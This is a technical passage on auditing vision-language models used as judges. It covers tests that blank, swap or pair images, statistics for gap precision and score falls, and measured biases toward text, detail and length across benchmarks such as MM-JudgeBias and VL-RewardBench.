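In the experiment by Cai and colleagues in which explanations made judges more lenient, opposing changes mostly cancelled out. The judges missed many more wrong answers but also accepted more correct ones, so average accuracy fell by less than 2 points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. One judge, Gemma 3-27B, became more accurate overall even though it got worse at detecting wrong answers. Cai and colleagues changed the text rather than the image, but the same kind of cancellation can occur when the image is removed.

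An audit should therefore give the number of corrected and spoiled verdicts alongside the gap. Counting changed verdicts also needs no labels, so a developer can do it on the answers that a judge grades in daily use. The count does need a baseline, because some verdicts change for reasons unrelated to the image's content. Khanbayov and Kurban re-encoded images without altering their content, and an average of 3.8% of verdicts changed anyway. Running the judge twice with the same image gives a baseline for random variation. If 4% of verdicts change between two identical runs and 5% change when the image is removed, the image has almost no effect on the judge's verdicts.

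### How precise the gap is

The saved verdicts also give the margin of error. Score each pair +1 if the image corrected the verdict, −1 if it spoiled it, and 0 if nothing changed. The average of these scores is the gap *g*. Their average square is *p*, the share of pairs on which correctness changed. Their variance is therefore *p* − *g*², and the standard error of the gap is

SE = √((*p* − *g*²)/*n*).

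If removing the image changes whether the judge is correct on 20% of 1,000 pairs, and the accuracy gap is 1 point, the standard error of the gap is about 1.4 points. The 95% interval is the gap plus or minus 2.8 points, so a measured gain of 1 point could be a true gain of almost 4 or a true loss of almost 2. Treating the two runs as separate samples, each with an accuracy near 65%, would give a standard error of 2.1 points, which is too large because both runs graded the same pairs.

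The formula allows a rough check on the results of Zou and colleagues. If correctness changed on 20% of the pairs, the standard error would be about 0.5 points on MLLM-as-a-Judge and 1.3 points on VL-RewardBench. GPT-4o's gain of 0.99 and LLaVA-1.6's loss of 1.01 would be borderline significant, LLaVA-OneVision's loss of 0.13 would be noise, and Llama's gain of 4.02 on VL-RewardBench would be clearly real. The broad finding still holds, since even the upper end of GPT-4o's interval on MLLM-as-a-Judge is only about 2 points, but the ranking of the judges by IRS mostly does not hold.

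These intervals are somewhat too narrow because many pairs share an image, and a judge that misreads an image will tend to fail on every pair that uses it. MLLM-as-a-Judge has 7,756 pairs of answers but only 4,414 combinations of image and instruction. Resampling whole images instead of individual pairs accounts for this. In *VisionQ*, Vu and colleagues similarly resample whole source papers.

Under the same assumption of 20% changes, an interval of plus or minus 1 point requires about 7,700 pairs. With 300 pairs, an auditor can detect a large dependence on the image but cannot distinguish a 1-point gain from a 5-point gain.

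Labelling errors add noise and also shrink the measured gap towards zero. If a share *e* of the labels is wrong at random, the measured gap is the true gap times (1 − 2*e*). With 10% of labels wrong, a true gap of 5 points is measured as 4.

### When the benchmark leaves little to gain

If a judge's accuracy without the image is *b*, seeing the image can raise it by at most 1 − *b*, because only the wrong verdicts can be corrected. In Chen and colleagues' study, GPT-4V matched 86.8% of the human choices on one sample without seeing the images, so the images could have added at most 13.2 points.

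A simple model gives a more realistic target. Suppose the judge finds the deciding fact in the image on a share *r* of the pairs, gets those right, and decides the rest as it would have done blind. If the pairs it can read are no easier to guess than the others, its accuracy is *r* + (1 − *r*)*b*, and its gain is *r*(1 − *b*). For a judge that uses the image successfully on 60% of pairs, the gain depends on the benchmark as follows:

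| Blind accuracy | Expected gain from the image |
|---|---|
| 50% | 30 points |
| 65% | 21 points |
| 87% | 8 points |

A gain of 8 points can therefore come from a judge that looks at most images carefully. But predictable labels do not explain Zou and colleagues' results. GPT-4o was wrong on 35% of the MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs when blind, so its gain of 0.99 points implies an *r* of about 3%. On VL-RewardBench, where text helped it less, the implied *r* is only 8%. Some of the missing gain may come from spoiled verdicts, which the calculation of *r* leaves out, or from pairs that GPT-4o can't resolve even when it looks. But GPT-4o had room to improve, since it reached 75.8% on MLLM-as-a-Judge when Zou and colleagues made it correct both answers against the image before choosing.

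Some parts of newer benchmarks are too predictable without the image for this test to be informative. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, trained small reward models on top of frozen VLMs of different sizes. In Multimodal RewardBench's safety and bias category, the reward model built on a 2-billion-parameter VLM scored 99.8%, while one built the same way on an 8-billion-parameter VLM scored 18.7%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to answer length, because the two models' scores correlated with it in opposite directions. When length predicts the label so well, a small gap between accuracy with and without the image is weak evidence about whether the judge uses images. Multimodal RewardBench results should be split by category before they are compared with a run without images.

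On the successor benchmark, Multimodal RewardBench 2, *MJ1* (2026) reports 70–76% accuracy for leading models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, both from 2025, and about 64% for the best open models. The judges had the images in these tests, so calculating image reliance scores would also require a blind run on the same pairs. A blind run makes sense for the reasoning task, where the judge compares written answers, but not for the tasks that compare generated or edited images, because removing the images would remove the answers themselves.

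### Building pairs that text cannot solve

The cleanest test uses pairs on which a blind judge does no better than chance. An auditor can often build such a set by balancing an existing benchmark. Suppose a blind judge gets 650 of 1,000 pairs right. The auditor keeps the 350 it got wrong and a random 350 of those it got right, so blind accuracy on the resulting 700 pairs is 50%. Adding the image should not improve the accuracy of a judge that ignores it, but should add about 30 points for a judge that uses it successfully on 60% of pairs.

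Keeping only the 350 failures, on the grounds that these pairs need the image, would overstate how much the image helps. Blind accuracy on them is zero by selection, so any random variation in the verdicts looks like improvement. If 10% of the verdicts would come out differently on a second blind run, accuracy would rise from 0% to 10% without the judge seeing the image. For the same reason, the auditor should measure blind accuracy on the balanced set with a fresh run rather than reuse the verdicts that selected it. The failures also contain more than their share of wrong labels, so the auditor should check them by hand first.

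Balancing against one judge does not guarantee that another will be at chance, because the two may have different biases. Selecting with several blind models helps. A method that works for every judge is to grade the same two answers with two different images, where one answer is right for the first image and the other is right for the second. Goyal and colleagues used this idea to balance the VQA dataset. A blind judge receives identical text both times. If it picks a given answer with probability *q*, it is right with probability *q* for one image and 1 − *q* for the other, so its average accuracy is exactly one half regardless of its biases. This method requires finding or making the second image.

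Editing the answer takes less work. Li and colleagues change one fact in a caption, so that "two brown horses beside a red fence" becomes "two brown horses beside a blue fence". The two versions have the same length, style and level of detail. A program can make these edits without a model, and theirs produced 22,000 pairs in ten seconds on one processor core. The edited fact still has to be as plausible as the original, because a judge could reject a caption about blue horses without looking at the picture.

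Khanbayov and Kurban found that text can reveal a planted visual error even when the task seems to require the image. Their questions showed a US map with one state highlighted and asked for that state's capital, and they tested whether judges preferred a correct line of reasoning to one with a planted visual error. Judges without the image detected the error almost every time, because the reasoning named the state and a judge that knew the capitals could spot the mistake. Removing the name from the reasoning did not help, because the question also named the state. Removing it from both did not help either, because the false capital was usually missing from the question's four options, so a judge could rule it out without knowing any geography. When Khanbayov and Kurban instead took the false capitals from the options, judges without the image detected between 36% and 64% of the errors, but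 the set had shrunk from 48 questions to 22. With so few questions, 64% is not distinguishable from 50%. They found the problem only because they tested the judges without the image, which is a good reason to do so before collecting any results with images.

### Judges that do depend on the image

In *VisionQ*, the evidence is in the images almost by definition. Each of its 309 questions shows two to four outputs from competing computer vision methods, such as depth maps or edited photographs, and asks which is best on a named criterion. The options are letters under the pictures, so none is longer or more fluent than another. The correct choice is the output described as best in the source paper, and guessing scores 32.2%.

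Vu and colleagues replaced the pictures with white tiles and reran six 2026 models as judges. Accuracy fell from 70.9% to 31.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 61.2% to 30.4% for GPT-5.3-codex, and from 45.6% to 29.8% for Gemma-4-E4B, the smallest judge. All six ended up near chance, and the 95% interval for each drop excluded zero. Refusals explain little of this, since only two judges declined to answer any questions, and they did so on at most 8.7% of them.

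These losses of 16 to 40 points are far larger than any in Zou and colleagues' table. The judges are newer, but the task may matter more, because only the pictures in *VisionQ* can help a judge score above chance. The result shows that current judges can base a verdict on images, but not that they will when two paragraphs of text offer an easier way to decide. A judge can also depend on the image without using it to answer the question. When Vu and colleagues replaced the named criterion with "Which output is better overall?", the judges kept 86–97% of their accuracy.

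Evidence closer to ordinary grading comes from judges that accept or reject one written answer at a time. Plain accuracy is a poor measure for them, because a judge that accepts everything scores well whenever most answers are correct. *OSReward* (2026), which tests judges of computer-use agents, instead averages the accuracy on true successes and on true failures. Cai and colleagues use a measure from signal detection theory,

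*d*′ = *z*(share of wrong answers rejected) − *z*(share of correct answers rejected),

where *z* converts a share into the matching point on a normal curve. It is zero for a judge that rejects both kinds of answer equally often, however strict or lenient the judge is. Cai and colleagues gave blank images to 11 of their 14 judges, a pool of models from 2025 and 2026, with and without explanations attached to the answers. In 40 of the 44 combinations of judge and explanation type, *d*′ was lower with the blank image.

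So the image does help newer judges tell right answers from wrong ones, even with persuasive text beside it, but they still don't do it well. With the image and no explanation, the average judge in the full pool of 14 rejected fewer than half of the wrong answers and 23.3% of the correct ones.

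## Blanking or swapping the image and comparing the judge's scores

Many judges give a single answer a numerical score, and often nobody has labelled the answers, so an auditor can't compare the judge's accuracy with and without the image. The auditor can instead have the judge score an answer with its own image, then blank or swap the image and have the judge score the same answer again. The results are easy to misread, because a score can change for reasons unrelated to what the image shows.

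### Four versions of the input

Suppose the image is a scanned budget, the question asks whether two sums in it add up to the stated total, and the answer says they do. The judge first scores the answer with the budget. The auditor then repeats the run with one of three changes:

- **A black image.** The judge still has the question and the answer. If the score stays the same, the text was enough to produce it.
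- **An unrelated image, such as elephants in water.** The judge has a picture, but the picture does not support the answer. This tests whether the judge compares the answer with the picture's content, while a black image also tests whether it penalizes a missing picture.
- **Neither image nor question.** Only the answer remains, so a high score can reflect only its wording, its internal consistency and its general plausibility.

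*MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) ran all of these tests on 26 judges. Its 1,804 samples are based on images from 29 existing benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote three new questions for each image, and human annotators picked the best one and rejected any that a person could answer without the image. Three models of varying strength wrote the answers. Each judge writes feedback on an answer, then scores it from 1 to 10.

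The samples are divided among nine tests. One replaces the image with a black one (205 samples), one replaces it with an unrelated image (202), and one removes both the image and the question (204). Of the other six, one removes only the question, one replaces the question with an unrelated one, and four make changes that should not affect the score, such as flipping the image or adding a description of it to the question. Lee and colleagues ran every judge three times.

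### Bias-Deviation

Let *y* be the score with the original input and *ŷ* the score with the changed one. Lee and colleagues measure the fall as

Bias-Deviation = E[max(*y* − *ŷ*, 0) / (*y* − 1) | *y* > 1].

This is the fall in score as a share of the largest possible fall, averaged over all answers that started above 1. A fall from 8 to 7 counts as 1/7, or 0.14, and a fall from 8 to 1 counts as 1. A rise from 8 to 9 counts as 0. A one-point fall counts for more when the first score is low, so a fall from 3 to 2 counts as 0.5. Lee and colleagues treat 1 as the ideal result when the image is missing or wrong.

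The table gives Bias-Deviation for some of the judges. The averages cover 30 configurations, because four of the 26 models ran both with and without reasoning.

| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image | Neither image nor question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.988 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.680 | 0.959 | 0.917 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, without reasoning | 0.539 | 0.973 | 0.838 |
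| Claude Haiku 4.5, with reasoning | 0.291 | 0.809 | 0.735 |
| o3 | 0.276 | 0.337 | 0.596 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 | 0.200 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.049 | 0.160 | 0.138 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 0.238 | 0.452 | 0.420 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.147 | 0.250 | 0.373 |
| Average | 0.287 | 0.516 | 0.547 |

For an answer that started at 8, the black-image average of 0.287 corresponds to a fall of two points, GPT-4.1 mini's 0.049 to a third of a point, and Gemini 3 Pro's 0.912 to more than six points. An audit should also report how the individual falls are distributed, because very different patterns can produce similar averages. For example, a judge that lowers every 8 to a 6 gets about the same average as one that lowers 29% of its scores to 1 and leaves the rest alone.

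In one published example, the question asks for the sum of the numbers along a spiral, with the total reset to zero after every 5. The answer is 6, on the grounds that only 1, 2 and 3 follow the last 5. GPT-5.1 gave this answer 10 out of 10 both with the image and with a black image. Although the black image showed no spiral, GPT-5.1 wrote in its feedback that "from the spiral in the image" the last 5 was followed only by 1, 2 and 3.

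The unrelated image lowered scores more than the black one in 29 of the 30 configurations. Claude Haiku 4.5's results show why an auditor should run both tests. An unrelated image took away 81% of the possible score, so Haiku evidently compares answers with pictures. Its black-image result is about average and, on its own, might suggest that it hardly uses images, because Haiku doesn't penalize an answer much when there is no picture to compare it with.

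Comparing two swaps gives the clearest sign of text dominance. When Lee and colleagues replaced the question with an unrelated one, Bias-Deviation averaged 0.976, and GPT-5.1 scored a perfect 1. When they replaced the image instead, the average was 0.516, and GPT-5.1 scored 0.296. These judges almost always penalize an answer that does not fit the question but often fail to penalize one that does not fit the image.

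Even a high result for the unrelated image is weak evidence that the judge examines images carefully. A judge can notice that a picture of elephants has replaced a budget without being able to read the budget. To test whether it can read the budget, the auditor needs a replacement image that differs from the original only in the detail that decides the answer.

### Reasoning, size and training as a critic

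Six of the models in MM-JudgeBias have versions with and without reasoning, and in five of them the reasoning version lowered its scores more when the image was black. The gain was largest for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which went from 0.113 without reasoning to 0.391 with it. The exception was Qwen3-VL-8B, at 0.336 for the Instruct version and 0.177 for the Thinking version. The developers trained those two versions separately, so reasoning may not be the cause. Reasoning is also not enough on its own, since o3, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini scored between 0.112 and 0.276 at high reasoning effort. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model's training affects its reliability as a judge in ways that don't show in its general ability.

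Larger models did not reliably do better. Qwen2.5-VL scored 0.141 with 7 billion parameters and 0.082 with 72 billion. LLaVA-Critic, a model trained specifically to grade, also had a lower overall score at 72B (0.628) than at 7B (0.647). The 72B version's grades were steadier under all four harmless changes, but they also fell less when the image was black or unrelated.

That overall score, the average of all nine tests, is a poor basis for choosing a judge because four of the tests reward scores that don't change. A judge that gave every answer an 8 would get 1 on those four tests and 0 on the other five, for an overall score of 0.44. GPT-4.1 mini's overall score is 0.57, and nearly all of its lead over the constant judge comes from the test with an unrelated question. The columns for the black and unrelated images are more useful for assessing text dominance.

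Lee and colleagues say the critic models are more reliable than one would expect from their base models. They did not test the base models, so their results cannot show how much the critic training helped.

### What score an uncheckable answer deserves

An answer can still be correct when the judge sees only a black image and can't verify it. A judge that lowers the score to 1 treats an answer it can't check as wrong. It would be just as reasonable to give a middling score that reflects how often similar answers turn out to be right. Under the grading prompt, the judge scores how well the answer follows the instruction given the image, and the prompt has no rule for a missing image.

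A high score is also defensible for some of the samples. One published example is a question about whether a building used for large-scale logistics is more likely to have textured brick or smooth metal panels. The answer is metal, because warehouses usually have it. A judge can reasonably find that answer plausible without a photograph, although the annotators were supposed to reject questions like this.

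Lee and colleagues address the objection by rerunning three judges with the option to answer "N/A". They found that the overall scores changed little when they excluded the abstentions, falling from 0.612 to 0.595 for GPT-5 mini, from 0.660 to 0.607 for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, and from 0.647 to 0.605 for LLaVA-Critic-7B. They conclude that the forced scores are a valid measure of bias.

Results differ greatly between tests, which the overall scores don't show. The last column of the table below counts each abstention as a full drop to 1, a rough way to credit the judge for declining.

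| Judge and changed input | Bias-Deviation, forced to score | Share of abstentions | Bias-Deviation, other answers | Bias-Deviation, abstentions as full falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, black image | 0.111 | 8.8% | 0.123 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5 mini, unrelated image | 0.183 | 4.0% | 0.214 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 mini, neither | 0.337 | 87.3% | 0.148 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, black image | 0.179 | 16.1% | 0.162 | 0.30 |
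| Qwen3-VL-8B, unrelated image | 0.214 | 45.1% | 0.357 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, neither | 0.410 | 95.6% | 0.117 | 0.96 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B, black image | 0.238 | 4.9% | 0.146 | 0.19 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B, unrelated image | 0.452 | 9.4% | 0.283 | 0.35 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B, neither | 0.420 | 20.1% | 0.238 | 0.39 |

The reply is fairly convincing for the black image, because the judges could decline to score but rarely did, and they gave most of the answers nearly the same score as before. But the prompt allowed "N/A" only when the instruction or response was unclear, nonsensical or impossible to assess. It did not mention a missing image, and a prompt that did might produce many more abstentions.

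The reply fails for the test with neither image nor question. GPT-5 mini declined 87% of those samples and Qwen3-VL declined 96%, so their forced scores mostly show what they do when they must give a number. Leaving out the abstentions makes this worse, because it discards the cases the judge handled well and computes Bias-Deviation from the rest, which is about nine samples for Qwen3-VL. The average of 0.547 for this test is therefore weak evidence about judges that are allowed to decline.

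The Qwen3-VL figure for the unrelated image is also uncertain. The abstention results list 0.214 for the unrelated image and 0.541 for a missing question, while the main results list 0.529 and 0.210. The two values were probably swapped in one of the tables. Depending on which is right, the option to abstain either raised or lowered Qwen3-VL's Bias-Deviation on the answers it still scored.

The debate over the ideal score matters in practice because images sometimes fail to load, and a judge that gives an 8 anyway will hide the failure. The simplest fix is to check for the image in code before calling the judge. With that check in place, the score a judge gives with a black image matters less than the score it gives when a real image contradicts the answer.

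### Falls caused by random variation

Bias-Deviation includes falls in score but not rises, so random variation between runs raises it. Suppose a judge ignores the image and scores an answer 8 half of the time, 7 a quarter of the time and 9 a quarter of the time. Its average score is the same with any image, but its Bias-Deviation is 0.049.

GPT-4.1 mini's black-image result is also 0.049, and Lee and colleagues report a variance of 0.5 between its runs, the same as the variance of the scores in the example. If its scores are typically near 8, the whole result could be noise.

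More generally, if a judge's scores vary around *y* with variance *v* and roughly follow a normal curve, noise alone produces a Bias-Deviation of about

√(*v*/π) / (*y* − 1).

GPT-5.1 has a variance of 0.6 and scores near 8, so noise accounts for 0.06 of its 0.192 on the black-image test, and most of the rest is a real fall in its scores. The two Prometheus-Vision critics have a variance of 2.4, so noise accounts for about 0.12 of their 0.163 and 0.167. LLaVA-Critic-72B has a variance of 0.0, so noise explains essentially none of its 0.147. The Prometheus-Vision critics rank slightly above LLaVA-Critic-72B on this test, but they probably react much less to the missing image.

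Comparing the result with a baseline from two identical runs works better than subtracting the noise value from it. Bias-Deviation between identical runs is the value a judge would get if changing the image had no effect. Subtraction would not be quite right because, when the real fall is large, random variation makes some falls bigger and others smaller, and these differences mostly cancel out. Lee and colleagues ran every judge three times, so they could calculate the baseline from their existing data, but they report only the variance. An auditor should also report the average of *y* − *ŷ* with rises included, because random rises and falls cancel out in it.

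Khanbayov and Kurban used re-encoded images, which can serve as a second control. They subtracted the share of verdicts that changed after re-encoding from the share that changed after an edit that reversed the truth. This removed the effects of random variation and of any sensitivity to how the image is stored, but they couldn't separate the two because they ran no condition twice.

### Irrelevant images that change the labels

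Even a score change well above the noise level does not show that the judge used the image's content. Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What the Image Shows*, tested this on a task where the image should make no difference. They took 200 English sentences, each with a phrase that can be literal or figurative, such as "kicked the bucket". They asked thirteen judges to sort each phrase into one of four classes, from fully figurative to fully literal, using only the sentence and ignoring any image.

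Each judge labelled every sentence three times, once with no image, once with an image of the meaning used in the sentence, and once with an image of the opposite meaning. Adding the matching image changed 20.5% of the labels, and adding the opposite one changed 19.4%. As a control, Omar and colleagues kept the image and deleted the instruction to ignore it, which changed 11.6%. The judges used their most likely output instead of sampling, so random variation should explain little of these changes.

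The label changes had almost nothing to do with what the images showed. The two images led to different labels in 17.1% of cases, and the label moved toward the meaning in the picture in only 37% of those. Agreement with the human majority was 54.4% without an image, 53.7% with the matching image and 54.7% with the opposite one. Comparing accuracy with and without the image, as the image reliance score does, would have shown almost no difference, although a fifth of the labels had changed.

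Omar and colleagues conclude that the labels depend on whether an image is present, not on what it shows. Their experiment doesn't fully support this, because both images depicted a meaning of the phrase and they did not try a blank image or one unrelated to the sentence. The 20% figure also may not carry over to grading answers about images, because the experiment used a text task with fine distinctions between classes, on which human annotators agreed only moderately.

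In a smaller experiment, Lee and colleagues had judges score answers to text-only questions, then added either a blank image or an unrelated photograph. GPT-5 mini's scores moved by 5.2% of the largest possible change in both cases. LLaVA-Critic-7B's moved by 2.9% with the blank image and 4.7% with the photograph. LLaVA-Critic gives practically the same score on every run, so the blank image must have caused nearly all of that 2.9%. An image with no content can therefore change a grade, though the effect is small.

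### Checking the direction of the change

To show that a judge uses an image's content, the auditor has to predict which way each score should move. One way is to take the design that holds a blind judge to 50% accuracy, with two answers and two images, and compare scores instead of verdicts. Write *s*(*a*, *I*) for the score of answer *a* with image *I*, where *a*₁ is right for *I*₁ and *a*₂ is right for *I*₂. The measure is

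[*s*(*a*₁, *I*₁) − *s*(*a*₂, *I*₁)] − [*s*(*a*₁, *I*₂) − *s*(*a*₂, *I*₂)].

If the photographs show a red mug and a blue mug, and the answers are "red" and "blue", the test subtracts the score for "blue" from the score for "red" with each photograph, then subtracts the blue mug's result from the red mug's. A judge that prefers the wording of the second answer might score them 5 and 8 with both photographs, which gives −3 − (−3) = 0. A judge that reads the color might give the right answer 9 and the wrong one 2 each time, which gives 7 − (−7) = 14. Random variation averages out because the calculation keeps the sign of each change. Any general effect of having an image also cancels, because every score involves a real one. Unlike the simpler swaps, this test needs answers known to be right.

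The judges in MM-JudgeBias all date from 2025 or earlier, and researchers have begun to run paired tests like this on newer ones. In *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show a judge pictures of a simulated agent moving through a grid world and ask whether it completed its task. They pair each successful run with one in which the agent takes the same actions but fails because of a small change to the world.

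GPT-5.4 accepted 75% of the successes and rejected 50% of the failures, but it judged both correctly in only 33% of the pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 25% and rejected 92%, and judged both correctly in 25% of the pairs. On a larger set of 432 groups, the two models judged both correctly in 32% and 9% of cases, compared with 25% expected from independent coin flips. Grid worlds are very different from ordinary photographs, and these judges may fail because they misread the pictures. But the low scores show that newer models can still fail to base a verdict on the one visual difference that matters.

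The same benchmark also shows that a judge's verdicts can be consistent but wrong. In another of its tasks, GPT-5.4 gave the same verdicts whether the pictures came separately or combined into one, but it rejected 94% of the successful runs.

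## Measuring the pull of detail, length, fluency and confidence

Removing or swapping the image can show that a judge relies on the text, but not which features of the text affect the verdict. An auditor can look for these features in existing verdicts by checking whether the judge is more accurate when the better answer is also longer or more detailed. The auditor can also change one feature of an answer without changing its facts, then have the judge grade it again. Researchers have studied how detail and length affect judges that see images, but have done little work on fluency and confidence.

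### Splitting pairs by informativeness

Zou and colleagues take the answers that GPT-4o marked as more informative from the text alone, and split the pairs into two groups according to whether people preferred the marked answer or the other one. The informativeness bias (IB) is the judge's accuracy on the first group minus its accuracy on the second:

IB = Acc(people preferred the more informative answer) − Acc(people preferred the less informative answer).

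A judge that always picks the more informative answer gets 100% on the first group and 0% on the second, so its bias is 100 points. A perfect judge and a judge that flips a coin both have a bias of zero.

On MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o was right on 85.3% of pairs when people preferred the more informative answer and 26.3% when they preferred the less informative one, a bias of 59 points. The second score is much worse than guessing, even though GPT-4o had the image in both cases.

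The overall accuracy hides this because the second group contains only 32% of the pairs:

0.68 × 85.3 + 0.32 × 26.3 = 66.4.

If the two groups were the same size, GPT-4o's accuracy would be 55.8%. Every 10 points added to the second group's share lowers its accuracy by 5.9 points, and once that share passes 60%, accuracy falls below the 50% expected from guessing. To predict a judge's accuracy on new data, an auditor therefore needs to estimate how often the more detailed answer there is the worse one.

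The table gives results for five judges on MLLM-as-a-Judge, with the images included. The length bias is the same kind of difference, but with the pairs split by whether people preferred the longer answer. The last column gives the accuracy each judge would have if the two informativeness groups were equal in size.

| Judge | More informative answer preferred | Less informative answer preferred | Informativeness bias | Length bias | Accuracy with equal groups |
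|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 26.3 | 59.0 | 32.9 | 55.8 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 82.2 | 29.3 | 52.9 | 26.7 | 55.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 80.4 | 33.3 | 47.1 | 25.8 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9 | 39.3 | 40.6 | 9.9 | 59.6 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6 | 39.1 | 29.5 | 19.3 | 53.9 |

LLaVA-1.6-34B, which is not in the table, had a bias of 60.2 points. On VL-RewardBench, the biases were similar for GPT-4o (58.6), Llama (55.4) and LLaVA-1.6 (60.6), and lower for Gemini (31.6). Sampling error on the larger benchmark is small, about ±2 points for GPT-4o, so it doesn't explain most of the differences between these judges.

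Phi-4 has the lowest bias towards detail in the table, but once the groups are equal, it is also the least accurate judge of which answer people preferred. An auditor should report the bias together with the accuracy on equal groups, since choosing a judge by its bias alone would favor one that guesses at random.

GPT-4o supplied the informativeness marks and was also one of the judges, so its preferences could have inflated its measured bias. This is unlikely to explain much of the result, because LLaVA-1.6 had a slightly larger bias when measured against the same marks.

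### How the image changes the bias

Every judge had a larger informativeness bias without the image than with it, by up to 18.6 points. Zou and colleagues also found that the image reliance score, the accuracy gained from seeing the image, was higher in the group where people preferred the less informative answer. These two results are equivalent, although the paper presents them as separate findings, because that group's gain minus the other group's gain always equals the bias without the image minus the bias with it.

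The finding shows how an overall gain near zero can hide a real effect. An image might raise a judge's accuracy by only 1 point overall but lower its bias by 18.6 points. If 32% of pairs are in the second group, the image must have raised accuracy there by about 14 points and lowered it in the first group by about 5. Seeing the image made this judge less likely to pick the detailed answer, which raised its accuracy when that answer was worse and lowered it when that answer was better.

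### Label errors

Some of the measured bias can come from wrong labels. When pairs are grouped by which answer is labeled better, wrong labels make up a larger share of the smaller group. Suppose the more informative answer is truly better in 750 of 1,000 pairs, and 10% of the labels are wrong at random. The labels then favor the more informative answer in 700 pairs (675 correctly and 25 wrongly) and the less informative answer in 300 (225 correctly and 75 wrongly). A perfect, unbiased judge would agree with 96.4% of the labels in the first group and 75% in the second, so its measured bias would be about 21 points.

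Subtracting 21 points from GPT-4o's measured bias of 59 would overcorrect for label errors. GPT-4o picks the more informative answer at similar rates whether people preferred it (85.3%) or not (73.7%), so mislabeled pairs change its results much less than they would change a perfect judge's. If 10% of the labels were wrong at random, its measured accuracies would imply a true bias of about 56 points, and if 20% were wrong, about 47. Label errors matter more for good judges, so a future judge with a measured bias of 20 points might have no preference for detail.

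Zou and colleagues do not report how many labels they changed when they corrected the data by hand. In one example, both answers advised pushing a toy car to the left to bring it closer to an American flag. The annotators had preferred the longer answer, which placed the flag to the right of the car and then concluded that the car should go left.

Errors like this one lower the measured bias. When annotators wrongly prefer the more detailed answer, the pair goes into the first group, and a judge that correctly picks the plainer answer loses accuracy there. Leaving such errors in the data would therefore make judges look less biased than they are. Correcting them by hand is also risky, because a reviewer who expects judges to favor detail may look harder for labels that hide this preference. Reviewers should not see the judge's verdicts or the informativeness marks while they work.

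### When detail deserves to win

People may be right to value detail, since an answer that correctly names a dog's breed is usually more useful than one that only says there is a dog. The measure partly accounts for this, because it counts a preference for detail against a judge only where people chose the less detailed answer. It uses the human choices as the standard, so the annotators have zero bias by definition.

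The weaker assumption is that people chose the less informative answer because the other one was wrong. That is true in one of Zou and colleagues' cases, where the correct figure was 5,200 million and the rejected answer gave 5.2 million. In another case, the question asked what a balloon was filled with. The preferred answer said a light gas, and the rejected one was more detailed but never answered the question. A judge could see that problem without the image. The second group therefore includes pairs where the rejected answer's details were false and pairs where they were irrelevant, and probably some where both answers were fine and the annotator liked the shorter one.

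To separate these cases, annotators can mark, before they say which answer they prefer, whether each answer contains a claim that the image contradicts. The auditor can then recalculate the judge's accuracy on the second group using only pairs in which the more informative answer contains such a claim and the other does not. Low accuracy on these pairs is much stronger evidence against the judge than low accuracy on the whole group.

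A judge that cannot make out the image also has a good reason to pick the more informative answer, since people preferred it in 68% of these pairs. But this doesn't fully explain GPT-4o's results. A judge that used the image correctly on 41% of pairs and picked the more informative answer on the rest would have the same 59-point bias as GPT-4o, but it would be about 81% accurate, compared with GPT-4o's 66%.

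### Separating detail from length

More informative answers are usually longer, so a judge that favored long answers would also show an informativeness bias. Gemini's results suggest that the two biases are different, since its informativeness bias is 40.6 points and its length bias is only 9.9. The gap is smaller for the other judges in the table. Zou and colleagues write that length bias is smaller by about 30 points or more for every judge, but their figures show gaps from 10 points for Phi-4 to 31 for Gemini.

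They then matched the answers for length. GPT-4o lengthened the shorter answer in each pair to roughly match the other, with instructions to repeat or pad the existing content without adding information. They kept only the pairs whose lengths ended up within five words of each other and measured the informativeness bias again.

| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, before | After matching | VL-RewardBench, before | After matching |
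|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 44.6 | 58.6 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.6 | 33.7 | 31.6 | 26.0 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 52.9 | 40.2 | 55.4 | 39.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 60.2 | 36.7 | 60.6 | 42.3 |

Between 61% and 83% of the bias remained when lengths matched, so length alone does not explain it. But the experiment does not establish that informativeness is the "root cause" of length bias, because the bias would also shrink if the judges had separate preferences for informativeness and length.

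The size of the remaining bias is uncertain because the padding changed more than length. It usually went into the less informative answer, which became repetitive. A judge that penalizes repetition would then pick the other answer more often, and the measured bias would be too high. The five-word filter also drops some pairs, and the remaining pairs may differ from the dropped ones. An auditor who copies this method should remeasure the original bias on the pairs that pass the filter, so that both figures cover the same pairs.

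### Padding one answer

Padding tests measure the effect of length more directly, because the judge grades a short and a long version of the same answer. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 lengthen answers without seeing the images and without changing the answers' original intent. Average scores on the 1-to-5 scale rose by 0.6 points with GPT-4V as the judge and by 0.75 with Gemini, or 15% and 19% of the range. Scores rose even though the scoring prompt told the judge not to let length influence its evaluation. The same prompt listed comprehensiveness and granularity among the criteria, which works against that instruction.

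Some of the rise may be due to added content. A rule to keep the intent of an answer still allows new facts, and GPT-4 could not check any detail it added against the image.

Lee and colleagues ran a better-controlled test on newer models. They took 200 answers and added redundant or filler sentences to each by hand, without changing the content. Five judges compared each original with its padded version, in both orders. Some judges strongly preferred the padded version, and in general filler distorted the judges' choices more than answer order did.

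This test measures the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the concise original. A judge that sees no difference in quality but has to choose will score about 50%, so only a lower score indicates a preference for filler. An auditor can also allow ties, so that a judge that sees no difference can say so.

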